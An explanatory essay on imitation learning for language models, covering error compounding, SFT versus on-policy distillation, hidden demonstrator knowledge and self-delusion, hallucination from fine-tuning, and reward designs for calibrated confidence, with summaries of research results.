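Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied a similar argument to language models in talks he gave in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.001, a model would get 90% of 100-token answers right, 37% of 1,000-token answers, and about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time can't be made reliable without a major redesign. Rohatgi and colleagues list him among researchers who have suggested that error growth is a fundamental limitation.

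LeCun's formula is the counterpart of the classical result for answers marked only right or wrong. If the whole answer is scored out of one point, whatever its length, errors can lose at most that point, and the classical limit falls from H²e to He. Under LeCun's formula, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is never more than ne, the same limit with the length written as n.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster on hard questions. Suppose the model makes errors on only a tenth of questions, at a rate of 0.01 per token. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it gets 90% of its 1,000-token answers right, because it always answers the other questions correctly.

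It also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If a model corrects 80% of its mistakes, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.0002 per token, and it gets 82% of 1,000-token answers right. Writing gives a model more chance to correct mistakes than driving does, because it can write "wait" and fix an earlier line. Models trained on long worked reasoning often do this.

Defining e more carefully removes both assumptions. Let eₜ be the probability that token t is the first one from which the answer can't recover, given that no earlier token was. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly the product of the terms 1 − eₜ. LeCun's conclusion requires eₜ to stay above some fixed level greater than zero as the answer gets longer. The formula can't show this, because eₜ depends on what training achieves.

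### Exposure bias

Researchers working on text worried about this before large language models existed. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues called it exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to the original author's text, not its own. The same year, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the author's tokens with the model's during training.

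Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger but lacks a demonstrator who can respond to the model's words. If the author wrote "She took the train" and the model replaces "took" with "flew", the training target is still "the train", so the model learns to follow "She flew" with "the train". With DAgger, the author would supply a new continuation for "She flew".

A long output can be poor even without accumulated errors, because the model may never have learned to predict the right next token even when all the earlier tokens are correct.

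### Why the loss need not grow with length

In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the length of the task doesn't matter. Their theorem covers behaviour cloning with the log loss and a realizable demonstrator, one whose policy the student model can represent exactly. If the demonstrator also always does the same thing in the same situation, then

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

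Here R is the highest possible total score for one episode, M is the number of policies the student could learn, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon H isn't in the formula.

For example, if a task is worth one point and there are a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5% chance of failure, the shortfall is at most 0.014 points, whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 100,000. A real network has infinitely many possible policies, so the theory replaces log M with a measure of how flexible the network is.

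The proof works because minimising the log loss fits the distribution of complete demonstrations, and the fit improves with the number of demonstrations, regardless of their length.

We still need to show that a clone that fits the recorded runs well will also score well. Foster and colleagues consider how often the clone departs from the demonstrator at least once in a run. If both start from the same situation, they do the same things and see the same situations until the first departure. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether we follow the demonstrator's run and check what the clone would have done, or follow the clone's run and check what the demonstrator would have done. So a clone that rarely departs from the demonstrator on the recorded runs will also rarely depart when it acts on its own.

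After a departure, the clone can lose at most R points. The shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance of a departure, however badly the clone behaves in unfamiliar situations.

Ross and Bagnell's result is still correct, but it takes the error rate per step as given, and training on the log loss makes that rate depend on the length of the task. Suppose that some number of demonstrations keeps departures down to 10% of runs, with one slip in each bad run. The error rate per step is then 0.001 for runs of 100 steps and 0.0001 for runs of 1,000 steps. LeCun's formula gives a success rate of about 90% in both cases. The lower error rate per token is achievable because longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from.

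### What the theorem needs

The model's flexibility must not increase with the horizon, which is plausible for a language model because it uses the same network at every position. If the learner had a separate rule for each step, as in some of the older theory, log M would grow in proportion to H. If each step can earn up to one point, R also grows with H, and the limit is again proportional to H².

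People also don't always continue a text in the same way. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker limit:

shortfall ≲ R × √(log M / n)

The bound still doesn't depend explicitly on H, the number of steps, but halving the shortfall now takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step is worth up to one point, so that R equals H, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall constant can grow as H². Online imitation has the same limit in the worst case, so asking the demonstrator more questions doesn't solve the problem in general.

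Real training also stops short of the lowest possible loss. The theorem allows a small excess, but this excess is summed over a whole demonstration. A model whose loss is always 0.0001 per token above the minimum has a total excess of 0.1 on a text of 1,000 tokens and 1 on a text of 10,000, where the guarantee is worthless. Izzo found that language models depart systematically from their data, so an excess of this kind is likely.

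Foster and colleagues tested the theorem with students that had the same architecture as their demonstrators. One student learned to make a simulated stick figure walk, and another learned to play the Atari game BeamRider. The gap between the walking student and its demonstrator changed little as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, and the BeamRider student did slightly better on longer episodes.

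The result was different for the task most like writing, in which a small version of GPT-2 had to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket was closed in the right order. With the same number of demonstrations, performance was worse for longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and the demonstrator's network weights did get larger with length. This is compatible with the theorem, but it means that the theorem guarantees little for any task that becomes harder as it gets longer, including much writing.

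### On-policy distillation

If cloning with the log loss is as good as online imitation, developers should gain nothing from the extra trouble of the online version. In practice, many report that they do. The usual method is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives a probability for each token that the student wrote. A common version trains the student to reduce

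Σ [log p(student) − log p(teacher)]

on average over its own answers. Each p is the probability that the model named gives to the token. The student learns to avoid tokens that it finds likely and the teacher finds unlikely. A teacher model can do this for millions of answers, which a human demonstrator couldn't.

SFT measures the mismatch between student and teacher on the teacher's answers, while on-policy distillation measures it on the student's. Suppose a teacher solves half of its geometry problems with algebra and half with diagrams. A student that always uses algebra has an average loss of only log 2, or 0.69, under on-policy distillation. Under SFT its loss is infinite, because it gives the diagram solutions zero probability. SFT therefore pushes a small student to attempt both methods, even if it can only do one well.

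Foster and colleagues accepted that online methods can still do better on particular tasks. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. An offline learner has to learn the pattern, whereas an online learner can get the first action wrong and learn how to correct it. In another example, an online learner can find out which demonstrator it is copying by visiting a state that the demonstrator never enters.

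Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived. Later papers offer more general explanations, each of which drops an assumption of the theorem.

### When no student matches the demonstrator exactly

Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption that some student can match the demonstrator exactly. They find that next-token training may then fail to produce the student closest to the demonstrator. The student it does produce can be farther from the demonstrator than the closest one by a factor of order H, the length of the output.

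An example shows how this happens. Suppose that the demonstrator writes texts of 1,000 tokens and chooses each token by tossing a fair coin between two words. Only two students are available:

- **Student A** is perfect for 999 prompts in 1,000. For the remaining prompt, it wastes half its probability at every token on words that the demonstrator never uses.
- **Student B** gives the two words probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4% at every token, for every prompt.

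Student A's average excess loss is 0.001 × 1,000 × log 2, or 0.69. Student B's is about 0.51, so B does better on log loss. But A can go wrong on only one prompt in 1,000, while B's tiny bias adds up over a long output. Suppose a text passes a test if it contains the first word fewer than 508 times. The demonstrator passes about 68% of the time and B only about 30%.

Minimising log loss selected the worse student because A's rare failure added to its loss at each of 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this effect can increase the error by a factor of roughly H log W, where W is an upper bound on the factor by which a student underestimates a token's probability. They also prove that any objective that sums separate losses for each token increases the error by a factor of at least order H in some cases.

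The proof of that broader result relies on an unusual case in which the best student's error is only 2⁻ᴴ. At 100 tokens, this error is so small that multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The problem is more serious for the ordinary log loss, where Rohatgi and colleagues have examples with larger errors.

A method called the ρ-estimator avoids the extra factor by comparing possible students on whole texts, using a fixed set of demonstrations, but it is far too slow for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token training, even for a simple class of models.

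This is a good reason to expect errors to grow when a small student copies a large teacher. But it doesn't explain why on-policy distillation would do better, because the ρ-estimator avoids the factor even though it is an offline method, and the limit also applies to some online methods.

### When the student can't write the teacher's answers

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that distance from the teacher is often the wrong thing to measure, because a student can write very differently from its teacher and still be right almost as often. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has more than 600 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its answers. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points and the lengths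 of the answers differed by a similar amount, but accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

They therefore look at the score directly and treat a complete answer as a single action, so H is 1 and errors can't accumulate. SFT can still fail. Suppose a teacher answers 99% of the time with a short proof that the student can't reproduce, and 1% of the time with a longer one that it can. The student needs to learn the longer proof but rarely sees it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed is inversely proportional to the share of useful answers. Here, that means about 100 times as many demonstrations as if every answer were useful.

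In the proof, the student can give one of two answers to each prompt, and only one of them is right. The teacher nearly always gives a third answer, which is also right but which the student cannot give. An offline student has to guess between its two answers until the teacher happens to give the right one of the two. An online student can try one and see the probability the teacher gives it, which is small if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

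Part of this advantage comes from richer feedback, because the online student learns from the teacher's probabilities while the offline student learns only from sampled answers. If there were only two possible answers, a developer could record the teacher's probability for each in advance, and the offline student would learn just as quickly. When answers are thousands of tokens long, nobody can list everything a student might try, so the practical solution is to have the student write its own answers.

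The feedback also has to favour good answers among those the student can write. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student by on-policy distillation from each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

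If this explanation is right, on-policy distillation should have no advantage when the student can represent the teacher. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so the student could in principle become identical to the teacher. They repeated this for several tasks.

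| Task | Student | Longest answer allowed in RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: reach a target number using given numbers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1,024 tokens |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT on worked reasoning | 4,096 tokens |
| DeepScaleR: harder mathematics, tested on MATH and AIME | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8,192 tokens |

In every case, students trained with SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy. Students trained with on-policy distillation were no more accurate and didn't learn faster. If errors had accumulated as in the classical worst case, the SFT students should have fallen behind on the longer answers.

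SFT did much worse when the answers came from a model that wrote differently from the student. On GSM8K, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95% of the problems right, but the student ended up well below it. A weaker teacher that wrote like the student was more useful.

### When the demonstrations contain mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that the student can represent a good demonstrator, but supposes that the student sees only a noisy version of that demonstrator. At each step, the noisy demonstrator does the right thing with probability 1 − η and otherwise does something random. The student has to match the clean demonstrator, who never makes these mistakes.

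A demonstration of H steps has no noise in it with probability (1 − η)ᴴ, which is LeCun's formula applied to the data. In the worst case, the steps after the first mistake teach the student nothing about the right path, so it can learn only from clean stretches. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations an offline student needs can then grow roughly as

(1 − η)⁻ᴴ

With 1% noise, that is a factor of 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

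Online imitation avoids this because the student chooses the situations in which it queries the demonstrator. If the student has written 500 correct tokens, the noisy demonstrator still gives the right next token 99% of the time. The demonstrator's earlier mistakes don't matter, because they aren't in the student's text. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed then grows at most as H², and in some cases doesn't depend on H.

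Most real mistakes are less damaging than this. A typo on a web page rarely makes the rest of the page useless, and a person who writes a wrong number may correct it two lines later. The exponential effect applies to mistakes that spoil everything after them, such as an early error in a long calculation.

The team's first experiment used a calculation of that kind. Small one-layer networks had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the running total at each step. In the noisy version, the teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About three demonstrations in 1,000 were free of errors. The networks learned nothing from SFT on more than a million of these noisy demonstrations.

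Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its answers at temperature 1, also failed. Random sampling made the student go wrong early, and the teacher's feedback was useless after that. Only a modified version called NAIL reached perfect accuracy. In NAIL, the student always picks its most likely token, and the teacher then gives feedback on the resulting text.

Without noise, SFT learned fastest. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because even in the supposedly clean version, the teacher gave random advice after the student made a mistake. The online students could receive this bad feedback, but the SFT student received none.

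The second experiment used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. The student started at 9% accuracy. At temperature 1, the teacher was right 60% of the time, and the best online methods brought the student to about 40%, well above SFT. At temperature 4, the teacher often produced random characters and got nothing right. SFT and standard distillation reduced the student's accuracy to zero, while NAIL raised it above the initial 9%.

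The result at temperature 1 supports Zhang and colleagues at least as much as it supports the noise explanation, because the student had about a quarter as many parameters as its teacher. Standard distillation failed in both noisy experiments, so although noise can explain why SFT does badly, these experiments don't show that it explains the success of on-policy distillation as developers normally use it. Noise much milder than that from a teacher at temperature 4 might have given a different result.

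### Does distillation help when the architectures match?

The two 2026 papers disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when the teacher is an RL-trained model with the same architecture as the student. Sriraman and colleagues write that it does, and use this as an argument against the representability explanation. They cite earlier work for the claim and don't test it on a language model. Zhang and colleagues did test it and found no advantage.

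Their test doesn't quite settle the matter. The student shared both the teacher's architecture and its starting weights, and in two of the tasks the teacher had been trained from those weights for only about 300 steps of RL. SFT may have worked because the student could represent the teacher, or because the teacher's answers were already close to what the student would write. The team also compared students with the actual teacher, mistakes included, whereas the noise explanation concerns a cleaner version of the teacher.

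A better test would keep the architecture the same and vary the other conditions separately. Some students would start from the teacher's original weights, and others from an independently pretrained model with the same architecture. The teacher's error rate would range from zero upwards, and answer lengths would range from 100 to several thousand tokens. Every method would use the same number of teacher tokens. One group of SFT students would also be trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. This would separate the benefit of richer feedback from the benefit of training on the student's own text.

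If representability is what matters, SFT should do as well as distillation in all of these conditions. If noise matters, the two should do equally well with a clean teacher, but with a noisy one SFT should fall behind as answers get longer. At 1% noise per token, 37% of demonstrations are clean at 100 tokens, 5% at 300 and almost none at 1,000. If SFT falls behind only in the students that started from different weights, even with a clean teacher, then neither explanation is complete, and what matters is how close the student is to the teacher when training begins.

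## What happens when the demonstrator knows things the model does not

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the student sees everything the demonstrator acts on. Writers often know things that aren't in the text. For example, a support worker answering a customer has the customer's account open, but the transcript contains only the messages.

In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that a clone becomes miscalibrated when the demonstrator knows things it doesn't, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. For example, a customer service worker might see a customer's plan on a screen and write "You're on the monthly plan" without asking. A model trained on thousands of such chats learns to state the customer's plan without asking, too. It can't see the screen, so it has to guess, but it states its guess as firmly as the worker did.

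### Guessing the hidden fact

Let h be the hidden fact and x the text that the worker writes. The frequency of x in the data is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. Sampling from P(x) gives the same results as a two-step procedure: draw a value of h at random, according to how common each value is, and then write what someone who had seen that value would write. A perfect clone therefore behaves as if it had pulled a fact out of a hat and reported it as an observation.

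Suppose that 70% of customers are on the monthly plan and 30% on the annual one, and that their messages give no clue. The clone says "monthly" to 70% of customers and "annual" to 30%, regardless of which plan they have. It is wrong this often:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

At a temperature near zero, the clone would always say "monthly" and be wrong 30% of the time. Asking the customer would remove the error. But the workers never asked, so any probability the model gives to a question increases its log loss. If they had asked in 2% of chats, the clone would also ask in 2%, even if it needed to ask much more often.

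A developer could put the account record in the prompt. Gao accepts that supplying all the missing information would solve the problem in theory, but people rely on so much unstated information that developers will forget some of it. The model gives no warning when they do. The same problem can arise when the demonstrator and the model have the same information but different abilities. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model cloned from that person would rarely use one either, even if it were bad at mental arithmetic.

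Calibration can refer to a model's probabilities or to its words. The clone's probabilities are perfectly calibrated because it gives "monthly" a probability of 70%, and that answer is correct for 70% of customers. Its words are overconfident because they express the certainty of someone who has checked. Gao's argument is about the model's statements and actions.

### When the model knows more than the demonstrator

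The model can also know things the demonstrator does not. A model that is better at arithmetic than the people it copies will still use a calculator as often as they did, if it copies them faithfully. Gao expects such a model to collect information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so that its decisions are no better than the demonstrator's. He considers this less dangerous than bluffing, but it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate what the model knows. A model could have both problems, in different subjects.

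A copy can perform below its ability, as the chess model Maia-2 does when it is set to play like a beginner and blunders. Language models do this imperfectly. Kang and colleagues found that models playing the role of less educated people usually make too few errors.

### Mistaking its own output for evidence

A guess also affects what the clone writes next. Once it has written "You're on the monthly plan", it predicts the rest of the chat from text that includes that sentence. In the training data, workers wrote the sentence only after checking the customer's plan, so the clone treats it as conclusive evidence. The probability of a monthly plan implied by its predictions rises from 70% to 100%, although it has received no new information.

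Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the bot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to saying cheeseburgers.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A clone that doesn't know opens each box half the time. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always had one in the recordings of the demonstrator, even though the real chance is one half.

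The mistake is easiest to see in the formula for updating beliefs. After an action a and an outcome o, the probability of each possible hidden fact is proportional to one of these products:

If the demonstrator chose a: P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

If the model chose a: P(h) × P(o | h, a)

Including the factor P(a | h) means treating the choice of action a as evidence about the hidden fact h, which is correct only if whoever chose the action knew that fact. In the theory of causation, an action that doesn't depend on the hidden fact is an *intervention*, written do(a). The model can learn from the results of an intervention, but its own choice of action is not evidence about h.

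A second example, with five slot machines, shows how badly the extra factor can mislead the clone. The demonstrator picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the clone picks machine 3 and counts this as a demonstrator's pick. The clone's odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, rise sixfold. If machine 3 then pays nothing, the clone divides those odds by only three, so they end up twice as high as before it played.

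In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds each, the clone settled on a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues treated the clone's picks as interventions, it explored more and was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Self-delusion differs from the growth of errors over a long output, because it would occur even in a perfect clone with unlimited data. It matters most when the prompt and the user's replies are ambiguous and the model can't get more information, and matters little when they reveal the hidden facts.

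### What the causal remedy costs

Ortega and colleagues propose that a model treat its own past outputs as interventions and everything else as ordinary evidence. Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the demonstrator's choices. Next-token training doesn't provide this knowledge, because it fits the frequencies of the text without identifying what caused it.

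The alternative is to train the behaviour directly. The model acts, and a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action, but the episode continues from the model's own action. This is similar to DAgger, and it also requires the demonstrator to be available during training. However, DAgger is unnecessary if the model can match the demonstrator exactly, whereas this method has to query the demonstrator however good the model is.

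Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem. If the model opens box 2 and the recording shows the demonstrator opening box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events would have this problem.

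A language model would also need to treat the same word differently depending on who wrote it. Chat software already marks which text came from the user and which from the model, so a model could learn the distinction. But training it only to continue recorded chats gives it no incentive to discount its own half.

### How much the text leaves open

Could a better model work out the hidden facts from the text? Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on this. They consider a speaker who intends a meaning M, in a context C, and produces an utterance U. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning has two parts:

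H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H measures uncertainty, so H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the part that only the context can remove. If we treat the customer's plan as the meaning, the messages leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and seeing the screen would remove all of it.

Cheng and Cotterell use this uncertainty to calculate the highest rate at which any system could recover the meaning from the utterance. The limit applies to a model of any size, trained on any amount of text. One of their tests uses Mandarin, in which a speaker can leave out "you" and ask "have chewing gum?" They took about 905,000 short lines from television subtitles, a fifth of which omitted the pronoun, and trained classifiers to identify the intended pronoun from the internal activity of six models. The limit was about 93% accuracy. A simple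 rule, which used the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time, and the classifiers did little better.

In the other test, a speaker described one of three colour chips to a listener who could see all three. A description such as "darkish red" is enough to pick out one of the three chips but not to identify its exact colour. The ceiling for getting within a fixed distance of the right colour was 70%, and all the models scored below it.

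The limit follows from a standard theorem of information theory, so the experiments could hardly have broken it. They are more useful as a measure of how much speakers leave unsaid. The limit is looser for a real chatbot than for these classifiers, because a chatbot can read the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context. They tested models of at most 14 billion parameters and expect larger ones to get closer to the limit. But increasing a model's size will not let it recover a fact that neither the prompt nor the training data reveals, so it has to ask, look the fact up or say that it doesn't know.

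### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to knowledge that a model should have picked up in pretraining. According to The Decoder, his example was a fine-tuning question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". Fine-tuning on this example teaches the model to retrieve what it knows if it learned the title in pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to make up answers it has no basis for, even though "Solo" is correct. Researchers call the plausible falsehoods that result hallucinations.

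Goldberg (2023) spells out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know might simply memorise it, which is harmless but of little use. Developers want it to learn something general from the example, and the general lesson is to answer whether or not it knows. The people who write the answers can't avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Training one model on another's answers causes the same problem in both directions, because the student learns to assert facts that only the teacher knew and to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but the teacher didn't.

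Readers of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT results showed less fabrication after SFT than either before it or after RL. Those results are a poor test of Schulman's claim because they covered tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts. Another reader asked why fine-tuning wouldn't just add the new fact to the model's knowledge, as pretraining does.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they had it answer each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model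 on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Stopping after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, left most of the unknown facts unlearned and did little harm. Training for 50 passes, until the model had learned everything, did more harm.

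| Fine-tuning data and test questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Half unknown facts; all test questions | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Only unknown facts; all test questions | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Only unknown facts; test questions the original model reliably got right | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The drop was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. It also occurred, though less severely, on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at answering questions about who founded something.

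Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew. The effect carried over to other kinds of question, which supports this conclusion. But forcing new facts into a network might also damage the old ones, and a model that answers every question would get the same score under either explanation. Long training on known facts alone did very little harm, so the length of training wasn't the cause.

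They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". For early stopping with half of the fine-tuning questions unknown, multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the following results.

| Answers to unknown questions in fine-tuning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

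By declining to answer some questions, the model lost seven percentage points of right answers and avoided 35 points of wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 61.8%, and longer training didn't reduce it. This weakens Goldberg's claim that only RL can teach a model to say when it doesn't know. SFT can too, provided developers first test what the model knows and write the training answers to match.

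The experiment used one model and very short answers, so the size of the effect may differ in current models or in essays. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews other work with similar results. In one study, models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that had accompanied unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. In another, names from newly learned facts became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

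### Invented facts before fine-tuning

SFT can't be the whole explanation, because base models invent facts too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well can be expected to invent facts even under ideal conditions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

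Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once. Then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that matches the statistics of the text has to mention unfamiliar people's birthdays about that often, and it will nearly always get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate is then at least about 20%, even if every statement in the corpus is true. The exact bound also includes small corrections and a term for miscalibration.

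Kalai and colleagues say that pretraining makes models well calibrated, which seems to contradict Gao, but they are referring to the probabilities a model assigns. If a model systematically gave likely statements too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its log loss, so training tends to correct the error. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. But even if a model's probabilities are calibrated, when it guesses a birthday it still states a date without saying how uncertain it is.

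A model can avoid such errors by giving up calibration in this sense. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no mistakes, but it is a terrible model of English text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that it persists through later training because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

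They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. The support model, with a 70% chance of being right about the monthly plan, would expect to lose two points by guessing and should say that it doesn't know. At a threshold of 0.5 it should answer.

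### Does reinforcement learning improve calibration?

Gao expected RL to help, because an agent that is consistently overconfident or underconfident earns less reward than a calibrated one. Whether this is true depends on the reward and what the model is allowed to do. The table shows the support model's expected reward for three replies. In the last row, the customer answers the model's question correctly.

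| Reward | State "monthly" | Say "I don't know" | Ask the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply: 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| One reply: 1 if right, −9 if wrong, otherwise 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat continues: 1 if finally right, less 0.1 for asking | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |

RL would teach the model to ask in the last case, as Gao hoped, but to guess when only a correct reply earns reward. The usual verifiable reward counts only correct replies, and the measurements show that models trained with it do guess.

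In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about a set of paragraphs and state its confidence in each answer. Information needed to answer had been removed from some of the paragraphs. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero is perfect.

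| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL, reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL reduced calibration error on the training task only because the model got more answers right. A model that gives 100% confidence every time has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and this model's calibration error matched its error rate on both the training task (37%) and the other tasks (46%). Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

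In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it learned mathematics by RL. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but a measure that counts only overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the reward. Even when a problem has many correct solutions, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one of them, and the model gets no reward for remaining uncertain. It then also gives very high probabilities to answers on similar problems, where it may be wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) and *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) give much the same explanation.

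The remedy in Damani and colleagues' experiment was to subtract a penalty known as the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. In the support example, saying "monthly" with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and saying it with complete confidence earns 0.40. Some other penalties that reward honest confidence would not encourage the model to choose the most likely answer. With the log loss in place of the Brier score, an honest guess with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer that is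 certainly wrong with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

*RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness and the Brier score in the same way. Damani and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their training task, but when Ma and colleagues tested the same reward on mathematics, the model was about 4% less accurate than one trained with ordinary RL. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident but more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, the training step that most improves accuracy also makes calibration worse. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible policy rather than the steps towards it.

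Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that the calibration reward changes only the tokens that express confidence. They also compare the stated confidence with how often the model succeeds over several attempts, which is a steadier target than whether a single answer is right. Across five sets of mathematics problems, their method reduced calibration error from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary RL. Gao had suggested something similar in 2021, a training penalty that would penalise corrections to a model's calibration lightly and any other change heavily.

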